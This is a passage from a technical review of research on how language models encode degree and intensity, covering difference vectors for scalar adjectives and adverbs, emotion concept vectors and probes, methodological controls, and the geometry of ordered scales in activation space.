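On WILKINSON, BERT ordered 57 of the 61 pairs correctly, word2vec 49 and frequency 46. BERT's lead over word2vec was smaller on CROWD, and on DEMELO it was only about seven pairs out of 548. The method of Cocos and colleagues did slightly better than BERT on DEMELO, but it combines phrase patterns, paraphrases and the SO-CAL word list, none of which BERT needed.

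Ties explain part of the difference between datasets, since they make up about 11% of the pairs in DEMELO and 15% in CROWD. If the method gets all the ties wrong, BERT's accuracy on the remaining pairs is about 73% on DEMELO and 87% on CROWD, compared with 65% and 71% for frequency. DEMELO is still the hardest of the three datasets.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki also tried predicting ties by treating two words as equal when their cosines differed by less than 0.01. This barely changed accuracy on DEMELO (0.644). On WILKINSON, which has no ties, it reduced the best score from 0.934 to 0.902.

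Their simpler alternative ranked the words on a scale by similarity to the strongest word, without any subtraction. Removing that word leaves 23 pairs in WILKINSON. This method ordered 21 of them correctly, while ranking by frequency ordered 17 correctly. On the other datasets, it beat frequency by only two to four points. It also requires someone to identify the strongest word first, which ranking with a difference vector does not.

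The difference vector needs few examples. A vector from the single pair "awesome" minus "good" scored between 0.653 and 0.659 on DEMELO, depending on the sentences used, which is slightly above the best result from a whole dataset. On CROWD it reached 0.709, three points below the best whole-dataset result. The pair "horrible" minus "bad" did worse, with at most 0.611 on DEMELO and 0.655 on CROWD. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that BERT learned better vectors for "good" and "awesome" because they are more common than their negative counterparts. But with word2vec the negative pair did better on both datasets, and they acknowledge that frequency doesn't explain this.

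The good results from "awesome" minus "good" rule out the possibility that the vector points mainly towards approval rather than strength. Such a vector would rank "bad" above "horrible". About half of the DEMELO adjectives that appear in two sentiment word lists are negative, so if the vector had reversed all the negative scales, its accuracy could not have been much above 45%, even with every positive scale right.

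The choice of sentences hardly mattered. When the vector came from DEMELO, ten randomly chosen web sentences and ten carefully chosen ones gave the same best accuracy, 0.739 on CROWD and 0.918 on WILKINSON. Carefully chosen photo captions gave 0.730 and 0.934. Some of the random sentences made little sense after substitution, such as one about a man who had queued the wrong way, which was used for the scale "wrong, immoral, sinful, evil". The ranking still worked, which suggests that BERT's activations encode a word's usual intensity in almost any sentence. Garí Soler and Apidianaki add that random sentences tend to use a word in its most common sense, which is often the one that belongs to the scale.

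With the vector "awesome" minus "good", accuracy improved after layer 3 and peaked in one of the last four of BERT's twelve layers. Most of the other vectors also worked best in the upper half of the network. But when the vector came from DEMELO, the best layer for WILKINSON was the sixth in two of the three sentence sets.

The rankings helped only modestly on a practical task. Garí Soler and Apidianaki used them to interpret 123 indirect answers, such as "It was a great ad" in reply to "Was it a good ad?" They took an answer to mean yes if its adjective was at least as intense as the one in the question, and reversed the result after a negation. Ranking with the best vector got 74.0% right, compared with 59.3% for ranking by frequency. Answering yes every time got 69.1%, six fewer correct answers than the best vector.

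### All the words in one string

Lin and colleagues gave the model all the words on a half-scale as a single string, such as "good great wonderful awesome", instead of placing one adjective at a time in a sentence. They shuffled each string ten times so that position would not reveal intensity, averaged each word's activations over the ten versions, and then computed the difference vector as before. They tested RoBERTa, a 2019 model with the same basic design as BERT but a different training procedure, as well as two sizes of BERT. They used fastText as the static baseline.

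| Model | Input | DEMELO | CROWD | WILKINSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | none | 0.637 | 0.685 | 0.836 |
| BERT-base | same sentences | 0.646 | 0.735 | 0.902 |
| BERT-base | one string | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.967 |
| BERT-large | same sentences | 0.695 | 0.731 | 0.918 |
| BERT-large | one string | 0.673 | 0.727 | 0.902 |
| RoBERTa-base | same sentences | 0.557 | 0.645 | 0.820 |
| RoBERTa-base | one string | 0.648 | 0.748 | 0.934 |
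| RoBERTa-large | same sentences | 0.595 | 0.682 | 0.836 |
| RoBERTa-large | one string | 0.664 | 0.752 | 0.934 |

BERT-base with strings had the highest accuracy, 0.967 (59 of 61 pairs). But with strings it ranked only four more pairs correctly on WILKINSON and about ten fewer on CROWD, and BERT-large did slightly worse with them on all three datasets in this table. Strings helped RoBERTa more clearly, raising RoBERTa-base's accuracy on CROWD by ten points, or about 34 pairs.

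Lin and colleagues report that every model beats fastText, and conclude that every model encodes rich information about intensity. But RoBERTa beat fastText only with strings. When the adjectives appeared in ordinary sentences, neither size of RoBERTa beat fastText on any dataset, and RoBERTa-large's best result was a tie on WILKINSON.

In a string, the activation of "good" can draw on "awesome" next to it, so the result may reflect the model's comparison of the words present. Lin and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that people notice differences in strength more when they see both words, and something similar may hold for the model. They illustrate this with one attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention step) in RoBERTa-base. In a text that describes four things as good, awesome, wonderful and great, this head links "good" to all four adjectives. They also say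 it is unclear why such unnatural input works so well, and one head in one example is too little evidence to explain it.

Simply mixing the words together would not improve the ranking. Suppose a string has *n* words with activations *h*(1) to *h*(*n*), whose sum is *S*, and attention adds to each word a fraction *α* of the average of the others. The new activation of word *i* is

*h*(*i*) + *α* × (*S* − *h*(*i*))/(*n* − 1) = (1 − *α*/(*n* − 1)) × *h*(*i*) + *αS*/(*n* − 1).

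The last term is the same for every word, so mixing with a fraction below one shrinks the gaps between the words but keeps their order along any direction. RoBERTa's improvement must come from attention that treats the words unequally, from later steps that respond to the contrast, or from the absence of a sentence. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because it removed the sentence and added the other adjectives at the same time. Giving the model each adjective alone would isolate the effect of the sentence. Another test would put "good" beside "adequate" in one string and beside "awesome" in another. If the position of "good" along the vector changed, the model would be computing at least part of the word's rank from the adjective beside it.

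Lin and colleagues also added the two end words of a scale instead of subtracting them. The sum keeps the topic the words share, so it should identify which scale a word belongs to. They scored each adjective as one divided by the rank of its correct scale, so an average of 1 means the correct scale always came first. BERT-base averaged 0.829 on DEMELO, 0.797 on CROWD and 0.997 on WILKINSON. These scores are inflated because each end word is part of its own scale's sum. In a version that compared each adjective only with the other words on its scale, the scores fell to 0.660, 0.461 and 0.941. Even so, the same activations appear to encode both the quality a word describes and, to some extent, its degree.

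### Whether the vector is pure intensity

Subtracting one word's vector from another's removes the meaning the two words share, which is why Garí Soler and Apidianaki call their vector "a pure and general representation of intensity". But subtraction keeps every difference between the words, not only intensity. "Awesome" is stronger than "good", but also rarer, more informal and likely to describe different things. Averaging over many scales reduces differences that vary inconsistently between scales, but preserves any that are usually in the same direction. Rarity is one of these, since the strongest word is the rarer one in three quarters of the half-scales.

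Frequency cannot be the whole explanation. On WILKINSON, ranking by frequency misorders 15 pairs, while the best BERT vector misorders only four, so BERT must get at least 11 of those 15 right. A vector that measured only frequency would get all 15 wrong. By the same reasoning, allowing for ties, BERT correctly orders at least half of the roughly 80 pairs that frequency misorders on CROWD. On DEMELO, the guaranteed share is under a quarter, which is too small to show much. Researchers could test the role of frequency more directly by removing a frequency direction from the activations before ranking.

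In *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) also tested the method in French, Spanish and Greek. They translated the DEMELO and WILKINSON datasets into each language and ran the method on BERT-type models for each language and on multilingual BERT. They used vectors from the translated datasets and from a single pair, the translations of "perfect" and "good". The table gives the best accuracy of each kind.

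| Language and dataset | BERT-type models | fastText | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| French DEMELO | 0.610 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| French WILKINSON | 0.701 | 0.642 | 0.567 |
| Spanish DEMELO | 0.670 | 0.656 | 0.585 |
| Spanish WILKINSON | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.576 |
| Greek DEMELO | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.596 |
| Greek WILKINSON | 0.750 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

The Spanish version of WILKINSON is the best evidence that frequency is not the sole cause. Ranking by frequency orders only 34 of its 59 pairs correctly, little better than chance, while the vector "perfecto" minus "bueno" orders 48 correctly. The French and Greek results on DEMELO are much weaker, with the vector barely ahead of frequency in one case and behind it in the other. The French and Greek models also generally did best in their earlier layers, so the advantage of upper layers in English BERT is not a general rule.

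The results for static vectors are another reason for caution about what BERT adds. In the same study, a fastText vector from DEMELO reached 0.852 on the English WILKINSON scales, or 52 pairs, only five fewer than BERT's best result. Much of the order must be recoverable from which words occur near each other in text, since static vectors contain nothing else. BERT seems to make the order clearer, and on CROWD the difference is large enough to take seriously. But even on CROWD, word2vec rose from 0.657 to 0.688 with a vector from five pairs, which closes more than a third of the gap to BERT's 0.739.

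The comparison also favours BERT because the researchers chose its best layer using the test data itself. For WILKINSON, they tried twelve layers with three sets of sentences and two source datasets, so BERT's 0.934 is the highest of 72 scores, while word2vec's score is the higher of two. If a method's true accuracy were 0.88 at every layer and each layer were an independent attempt on 61 pairs, the best of twelve layers would on average score about seven points too high. The real inflation is probably smaller because neighbouring layers usually produce similar rankings, but choosing the layer on one dataset and testing it on another would avoid this bias. The small number of pairs adds to the uncertainty, especially since several pairs come from the same half-scale and tend to be right or wrong together.

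Garí Soler and Apidianaki put the idea of a general intensity vector to a harder test in 2021. Adjectives such as "wooden" and "chemical" classify things without expressing degree. If the vector captured intensity in general, these words should lie at right angles to it, while mild adjectives should point away from it and strong ones towards it. The researchers tried to separate 443 scalar adjectives, which do express degree, from 443 classifying ones by the absolute value of each word's cosine with the vector. This time they chose the layer on separate development data.

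The cosine classified 54.9% of the test words correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Frequency classified 66.9% correctly, and the number of dictionary senses 71.4%. The BERT activation did contain the information, because a classifier that used all of it was right 94.6% of the time. Even similarity to the single word "good" gave 88.8%.

This result weakens the claim that the vector is pure and general more than it weakens the rankings. The test assumes that a cosine of zero means no intensity, but nothing in the method fixes the zero point. An adjective of middling strength could lie at right angles to the vector, and if all BERT activations share some common component, every cosine will shift. Neither problem would change the order within a scale. The vector can therefore be used to compare words that someone has already placed on the same scale, but it doesn't measure how much degree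 an arbitrary adjective expresses.

The evidence for a shared direction is favourable but incomplete. A vector from one pair of merit words ranks scales such as dim, gloomy, dark, black better than chance, and word frequency does not explain the success of vectors from other datasets on the English WILKINSON scales. But none of these studies reports how well a vector works on each quality separately, so an average of 0.739 could come from moderate success on every scale, or from near-perfect success on scales close in meaning to the source scales and failure on the rest.

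### Intensifiers

Adverbs such as "slightly" and "very" change the degree an adjective expresses. Comparing them is cleaner in one respect, because the adjective stays the same. In *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*, Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023) applied the difference vector to eight of these adverbs, which they ordered as hardly, slightly, basically, pretty, quite, very, really, completely. They also tested eight adverbs of frequency, from "never" to "always", and eight of likelihood, from "maybe" to "definitely". They set the order themselves from dictionary definitions, without ratings from other speakers.

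They placed each adverb before the same 40 common adjectives. In one version of the method, they ranked the adverbs' own activations along the difference between the two ends of their scale. In a new version, they measured how each adverb changes the activation of the adjective after it. For "very good", they subtracted the activation of "good" on its own from its activation after "very", then took the cosine of the result with the same end-to-end vector. Both versions have an advantage that the adjective tests ruled out, because the direction comes from the same scale it ranks.

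The results were nevertheless weaker than for adjectives. The new version ordered 60% of all adverb pairs correctly with BERT-base, 64% with BERT-large and 53% with RoBERTa. For the degree adverbs alone, its rank correlations with the expected order were 0.32, 0.39 and 0.64, and the simpler version's were 0.68, 0.36 and 0.54. With only eight words, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these does. Correlations for likelihood adverbs were much higher, up to 0.96 with BERT-base. For frequency adverbs, RoBERTa's correlation was negative in both versions, even though the direction ran from "never" to "always".

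Lorge and Pierrehumbert suggest that full scales may be harder to rank than half-scales. Their degree scale starts at "hardly", which is close to a negation, so a single direction has to cover the step from denial to weak assertion as well as the step from "quite" to "very". Adverbs also appear in almost any context, so context gives a model less information about their meaning than about the meaning of "freezing" or "delicious". The low scores therefore show only that the method, which ranks adjectives fairly well, does not reliably recover the order of the adverbs. BERT may still represent the difference between "slightly good" and "very good".

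### The missing work on decoders

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the difference-vector rankings on a decoder or examined how a decoder's activations represent intensifiers, so it is unknown how well the method would work on current models. Lin and colleagues tested the decoders Falcon and GPT-4, but only through prompts and word probabilities. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) cites nothing later than 2024 in its review of work on scalar adjectives and adverbs.

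A decoder's activation for an adjective doesn't reflect the words that come after it, and a repetition of the work on adjectives would have to account for this. Intensifiers avoid the problem because they come before the adjective, so a decoder's activation for "good" in "very good" can reflect "very". The existing method could be used on a newer model to compare that activation with those for "good" alone and after "slightly".

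Recent work on intensifiers has examined models' outputs. Gao, Ding and Liu (2025), in *MASP*, built a multilingual dataset for comparing models' understanding of phrases such as "slightly long" and "very long" with people's. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 what share of their time architects should spend on innovation. Each instruction used one of ten adverbs to say how much more time to spend, such as "slightly" or "substantially" more. In 30 runs per adverb, the ten adverbs produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, "moderately" gave 45%, and "dramatically" and "drastically" gave 70%.

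When Tabach told the model that the current share was 0% or 5%, strong adverbs produced answers about 40 percentage points higher than weak ones. At 75%, every adverb produced an answer of 80%. The model evidently represented the order of the adverbs to some extent, since its answers followed that order closely when the share had room to rise, but the same adverb led to very different increases in different situations.

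These answers cannot show how the model stores the adverbs. The four mild ones may have distinct activations that all lead to 50%, or the model may treat them as the same from an early layer. The mild adverbs may also have had no influence on the answer, since 50% could be the model's default response to a request for more, and Tabach did not test an instruction without an adverb. The expected order is also Tabach's own, and no people did the same task for comparison.

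## Reading degree from whole sentences

A passage can convey a high degree of a quality without naming it. "I read it twice in one weekend" is strong praise for a book but contains no scalar adjective. Researchers who study decoders mostly use whole passages, such as stories, reviews and requests to a chatbot, and look for a number in the activations that rises with the degree the passage conveys.

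### Regression probes and concept vectors

One way to get such a number is to fit a regression probe. The researcher collects texts that people have rated, records an activation *h* for each, and looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring

*w* · *h* + *b*

close to each text's rating. The weights form a direction, so the probe is a projection with an adjustable scale and zero point. Activations in current models have thousands of entries, so with fewer texts than that, some choice of weights will usually reproduce even random ratings exactly. Ridge regression discourages this by minimising

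Σ (rating − *w* · *h* − *b*)² + *λ*|*w*|²,

where the last term penalises large weights. The penalty also pulls predictions towards the average rating, which can reduce the error without improving the order. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example from ratings that models produced in answer to prompts. Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error for arousal (how agitated or energised a text is), but its ratings clustered near the average and correlated with human ones at only 0.19.

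The other tool is a concept vector, which is the average activation on texts that express a concept minus the average on baseline texts. The difference vector for adjectives is computed the same way, but from two words instead of two sets of texts. A concept vector is computed without using people's ratings, so if positions along it rise with those ratings, the vector wasn't fitted to make them do so. But what it represents depends on the baseline. Subtracting the average for sad stories from the average for happy ones gives a vector that mostly reflects polarity, whereas using contented and ecstatic stories would come closer to intensity.

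### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of such vectors is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who feels that emotion. They computed each emotion's vector by averaging the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all the stories for that emotion, and subtracting the average across emotions. To remove features unrelated to emotion, they found the main directions of variation in neutral transcripts, enough to cover half the variance, and removed these from every vector.

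The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounted for 26% of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and ran from serene, reflective states to angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also had human ratings, position on the first component correlated at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant the emotion is), and position on the second correlated at 0.66 with arousal.

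Neither figure shows that the model orders words on the same side of neutral. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, so polarity alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose human ratings are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and an axis gives every pleasant emotion 1 and every unpleasant one −1. The correlation is then the average absolute rating divided by the ratings' standard deviation, or 0.5/0.577 = 0.87. An axis could therefore exceed 0.81 without distinguishing "content" from "overjoyed".

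Arousal is closer to intensity, and Sofroniew and colleagues describe it that way, but a high degree of an emotion can come with low arousal, as in deep serenity.

The words themselves also account for much of the arrangement. Sofroniew and colleagues call the arrangement unsurprising and suggest that a simple embedding of the emotion words might show something similar. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) measured this in models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. At the layer chosen for analysis, the correlation with valence was 0.71–0.78, and more than half of it was already present in the starting vectors, before any layer had run. The correlation with arousal rose from 0.13–0.18 in the starting vectors to 0.36–0.67 at the chosen layer, so the layers contributed relatively more to arousal.

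Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis on two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with nine stories per emotion. At the best layer, the correlations with valence were 0.76 and 0.83. The correlations with arousal were at most 0.21 when Apertus had written the stories, but reached 0.45 and 0.41 when Gemma had written them. A weak result for arousal may therefore be due to the texts rather than the model under study.

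### Raising the dose

Comparing emotion words mixes differences of degree with differences of kind. Sofroniew and colleagues also varied a quantity within a fixed prompt, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and measured the emotion vectors' readings just before the model's reply. The readings changed as the amount went from safe to dangerous. In a related prompt, where a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more, early layers showed no systematic difference between 1,000 and 8,000 mg at the number itself. In late layers the "terrified" reading was higher for 8,000 mg, and the gap was widest just before the reply. The model must have combined the number with its context.

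*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) tested more amounts in three open models with eight or nine billion parameters, using 1,036 concept vectors. Each vector was computed from the difference between stories about a concept and stories about its opposite. The tests covered nine amounts of Tylenol from 1,000 to 9,000 mg, nine of cough syrup from 100 to 900 ml, and fourteen of ibuprofen from 100 to 19,200 mg. To control for the effect of larger numbers alone, another test varied the steps a user had walked from 1,000 to 9,000. In all three models, readings on the plotted vectors rose with the drug amounts and barely changed with the steps.

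However, the researchers had chosen those vectors because they showed this behaviour. For each model, they plotted the two vectors with the largest average rise from the lowest to the highest drug amount, after subtracting any rise for steps. Some of the 1,036 vectors would probably have scored well by chance, and the researchers compared the chosen ones with only one random direction per model. They could have avoided this problem by choosing the vectors on Tylenol and testing them on ibuprofen.

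Even a smooth rise may reflect the model's growing certainty that the user has taken an overdose rather than a rising degree of fear, much as a feature's salience can grow while its degree stays the same. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) provides texts that could help separate these explanations, but it does not run the test. The texts contain no emotion keywords and come in moderate and peak versions, such as irritation that builds over a working day and rage at a betrayal. Probe readings should be higher for the peak version if the model represents degree, and about equal for both if it only sorts texts by emotion. The set also includes vivid but unemotional passages, which can show whether a probe is responding to rich description instead of emotion.

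### Why separating good from bad is not enough

Many probes learn only to tell two opposites apart. Such a probe can be perfect at that task and still misorder the words on each side. Here is an invented example with two coordinates:

| Word | Activation | Position on the favourable–unfavourable direction |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | 1 |
| excellent | (0.8, 3) | 0.8 |
| terrible | (−0.8, 3) | −0.8 |
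| bad | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The favourable words average (0.9, 2) and the unfavourable ones (−0.9, 2), so the concept vector is (1.8, 0). It separates the two groups completely, but it ranks "good" above "excellent" and "terrible" above "bad" because it gives no weight to the second coordinate, which represents intensity. No other direction ranks all four words by merit either. Any direction that puts "excellent" above "good" and both above "bad" must give the second coordinate positive weight, which also puts "terrible" above "bad".

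A classifier's training labels treat "good" and "excellent" alike, so training doesn't reward it for finding their order. Scherbakov and colleagues also found that very different directions can separate the same opposites. They measured separation by AUROC, the chance that a random story about the concept scores higher than a random story about its opposite. With only eight stories on each side, the median AUROC on new stories was between 0.81 and 0.93 in the three models. But two vectors for the same concept, each built from a different set of eight stories per side, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. Vectors this different could easily rank the middle grades differently. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine similarity was above 0.9.

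*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) measured polarity and intensity separately in Gemma-2-9B-it. Its prompts described a game in which one choice brought pain or pleasure, with the intensity given as a number from 1 to 10 or as one of eight labels from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Pain and pleasure were perfectly separable from the first layers. For intensity, regression probes on the residual stream at the final token explained at most 65% of the variance in the numerical ratings for pain and 64% for pleasure. The best rank correlations with the verbal labels were 0.71 for pain and 0.83 for pleasure.

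Bianco and Shiller computed these scores on the same prompts they used to fit the probes, and the reported rank correlations are values that eight ranked items can produce. A probe with thousands of weights can reproduce eight ranks exactly, so the scores are little evidence of how the probes would do on new prompts. Their word-count baseline for polarity is also puzzling. Its AUROC was at most 0.74, but every prompt contained "pain" or "pleasure", so counting words should have separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly.

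### Probes that use graded labels

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, fit their probes to graded scores. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, and used the answers to score each character on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. They then gave the model a description of each character and recorded its activations. For each trait, they averaged the activations over all characters with the same score and used least squares to predict the score from the average.

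With ten questions per trait and five possible answers, there are at most 41 different scores, so the probe can fit the averages perfectly whether or not the model represents degree. Frising and Balcells also tested the probes on new material, using adjectives associated with the high or low end of each trait. The probes separated the two groups cleanly, best in the middle to late layers, but this again tests only whether they can tell opposites apart. Adding the directions to the activations changed which questionnaire statements the model chose about itself but had little effect on its open-ended answers.

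Scherbakov and colleagues came closer to testing degrees of merit. They took 1,000 Amazon reviews of similar length for each of four ratings (one, two, four and five stars), and subtracted the average activation for one-star reviews from the average for five-star reviews to get a direction. At all 37 layers they measured, the averages of the four groups fell along this direction in order of rating. The two- and four-star reviews were not used to compute the direction, so the method did not guarantee where they would fall.

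Group averages can still fall in the right order if the model does not represent degree. Suppose the model registers each review only as favourable (1) or unfavourable (0), and the favourable share is 2% for one-star reviews, 15% for two, 85% for four and 98% for five. The averages are in order, though no single review has an intermediate value. Word choice may be enough to produce such differences. Scherbakov and colleagues probably used Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, so the 37th set of activations is presumably the starting vectors, which contain no information about context. They report an AUROC of 0.978 for one-star against five-star reviews. Comparing four-star with five-star reviews would be a better test of how the model represents "good" and "excellent".

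Probes can also predict grades without assuming that the grades lie along one direction. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) studied medical claims with four grades of evidence. One readout takes a probability for each grade and averages the grades, weighted by those probabilities, so probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for grades 1 to 4 give a score of 3. This can work even if each grade has its own direction, as under tiling. The study also used ridge regression, which must place all four grades along one direction.

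### Controls for a claim about degree

| Control | What the researcher does | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Refits the probe after assigning the ratings to texts at random | A good score that comes only from the probe's flexibility |
| Unseen words | Tests on texts whose words of degree did not appear in training | A memorised list of words and their ratings |
| Unseen scales | Fits on merit, for example, and tests on temperature | A direction that is specific to one scale |
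| Matched frequency | Compares mild and strong words that are equally common | Rarity as a substitute for intensity |
| Extremes to middle | Fits on the lowest and highest grades and tests on those between | An order that the fit itself imposed on the middle grades |

Comparing results with those from shuffled ratings matters most when there are few examples. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) used ridge regression on several principal components to recover a model's own ratings of 27 emotion labels, and reports correlations of 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. An ordinary regression with ten unrelated predictors explains on average 10/26 of the variance in 27 random ratings, a correlation of about 0.62. Ridge regression would fit random ratings less closely, but the baseline is still well above zero unless the correlations are computed on labels left out of the fit.

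*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a two-dimensional map of emotions at each layer with human ratings of valence and arousal, then repeated the comparison with the emotion labels shuffled. The real labels matched significantly better in 36 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral-7B's 32. This rules out chance as the explanation for most of those layers, but the match could still come from polarity alone, because shuffling removes the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions as well as any order of intensity. A stricter test would shuffle the labels separately among the pleasant emotions and among the unpleasant ones.

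A scale that passes the test on middle grades may still be gently curved.

### The choice of layer

Different kinds of information become readable at different depths. According to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes on early layers can detect whether a text is emotional, but only probes on middle to late layers can identify which of eight emotions it conveys. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted regression probes to ratings such as pleasantness, and the probes failed in early layers but worked well near the end. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the pattern differed between models. In Apertus, the correlation between the first principal component and valence was near zero for the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma, using stories written by Apertus, the correlation was high in early layers and fell to near zero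 by layer 18. The overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors changed little at that point, so valence was probably still present but no longer the main source of variation.

The direction for a concept also changes from layer to layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured this for 17 concepts, including sentiment, certainty and urgency, in 29 models. At each layer, Henry computed a concept vector from sentences that did and did not express the concept. He then divided the layers into zones around each point where the two kinds of sentence were furthest apart, and compared the vectors at the start and end of each zone. In the August revision of the report, the mean cosine between the start and end vectors is 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees, over 493 pairs of concept and model.

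Noise explains only part of this. When Henry computed two vectors at the same layer, each from a different half of the sentences, the cosine between them averaged 0.970. But he measured this where the concept was clearest, and vectors at the start of a zone are probably noisier. The mean also depends on how the method divides the layers, because vectors turn less within narrow zones.

A turn of this size doesn't require the model to erase the earlier direction. If the concept's vector starts with length 1 and later layers add a component 3.4 times as long at right angles to it, the cosine between the old and new vectors is

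1/√(1 + 3.4²) ≈ 0.28.

The original component is still there, and a probe from the earlier layer might still work. But a step of length 1 along the new direction changes that probe's reading by only about 0.28, so noise could more easily hide a small difference, such as the one between "good" and "great".

Henry expected probes to work best just after a zone ends, where the concept's direction has stopped turning. In 341 of the 493 pairs, removing the direction there weakened the concept more than removing it at the zone's peak. But compared with removing it at other layers of similar depth, the effect was larger in only 263 pairs, little more than half. The advantage over the peak came from using later layers rather than from the direction having stopped turning.

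Researchers should therefore compute and test a direction for degree at the same layer. Two layers may rank the words in the same order, each along its own direction, even if the cosine between those directions is low. Henry's concepts are all contrasts between two kinds of sentence, so it is unknown how far a direction for intensity within a half-scale turns between layers.

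## The shape of a scale in activation space

The degrees on a scale can lie on a curve and still fall in the correct order along one direction. To find the scale's shape, researchers therefore examine the activations of all the degrees together, including the distances between them.

### Principal components and distances

Researchers usually average the activations for each degree over many sentences, subtract the mean of these averages and apply principal component analysis. The first component is the direction in which the averages vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. If the averages lie on a straight line, the first component accounts for all their variance. When *N* degrees are all equally far apart, as in the extreme case of tiling, the variance is split equally among *N* − 1 components.

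An ordered scale can easily fall between these extremes. Suppose the activations of four words all have length 1, and the cosine between two words halves with each step between them on the scale. It is then 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for words two steps apart and 0.125 for the two ends. These invented numbers give the following positions:

| Word | First component (52% of variance) | Second component (29%) |
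|---|---|---|
| good | −0.63 | 0.38 |
| great | −0.32 | −0.38 |
| wonderful | 0.32 | −0.38 |
| awesome | 0.63 | 0.38 |

The first component orders the words perfectly, although it accounts for only about half the variance. The second separates the middle words from the end words, so a plot of the two components shows an arch. The step from "good" to "great" has a cosine of −0.25 with the step from "great" to "wonderful". Words can therefore be in perfect order along one direction even when that direction explains only part of the variance and the steps between words point different ways.

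Arches like this one follow from ordinary regularities in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, analysed word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often words occur near each other. They assumed that how often two words occur together depends only on how common each word is and how far apart the two are on some scale. They proved that each principal component of the embeddings is then a wave along the scale. For a scale with two ends, such as historical years, the slowest wave runs from one end to the other and the next forms an arch. For a cycle, such as the months, the two slowest waves form a circle. They found the predicted shapes both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. The months still formed a circle when the researchers removed all the statistics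 on months occurring together, because many other words, such as "ski", also belong to a season.

A bend in a plot is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports curves of this kind for temperature, and *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) attributes the extra ripples in some of these curves to squeezing a curve into few dimensions. Karkada and colleagues tested their theory on times and places, so it is unknown whether adjectives of degree occur together in the regular pattern the theory requires.

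Distances between activations can also show how a model spaces a scale, if the scale has known distances for comparison. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in the same five sentences and measured all 325 distances between their average activations. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B, these distances had a rank correlation of 0.93–0.96 with differences between the numbers' logarithms, but only 0.51–0.69 with differences between the numbers themselves. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Nouns matched to the numbers for frequency showed no such gradient, so rarity is unlikely to explain the pattern.

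Cacioli also trained a linear probe on the 26 numbers. Because each activation had 4,096 entries, far more than the number of examples, the probe fitted perfectly at every layer and couldn't be used to find where the model represented magnitude best. Measuring distances between activations avoids this problem, but adjectives have no agreed spacing to compare those distances with.

### Sizes, digits and months in a pretrained model

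Singh, whose small networks arranged items along a line, looked for the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained decoder. Singh gave the model the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months and a set of adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic", each by itself, and averaged the activations across tokens when a word had several. A model may not represent order on its first component, so Singh used the best correlation between rank and any of the first three components.

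The digits reached about 0.81 on the second component, while the first component mostly separated 0 from the other nine digits. The months reached 0.41. Singh gives no comparable figure for the sizes in the text and ranks them inconsistently. Singh first writes that digits come out most cleanly and sizes moderately, but then writes that sizes form the tightest ordering, and the closing summary also puts sizes ahead of digits.

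Taking the best of three components inflates the correlation for a short list. For eight words in random order, the best of the three correlations (ignoring sign) has a median of about 0.5 and exceeds 0.7 about one time in six. For twelve items the median is about 0.39, so the result for the months is close to what a random order would give. The result for the digits is much better than chance, since ten items in random order would reach 0.81 only a little over 1% of the time.

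Singh attributes the weak result for months to the calendar being a cycle, which cannot fit on a straight line. But a clean circle would have produced a higher correlation. If twelve evenly spaced months form a circle in the first two components, position along the best axis across the circle correlates with month number at 0.79. Even if that correlation is split equally between the two components, each still correlates with month number at 0.79/√2 = 0.56. The circle may lie in lower components, or the model may not form one when given a month's name on its own.

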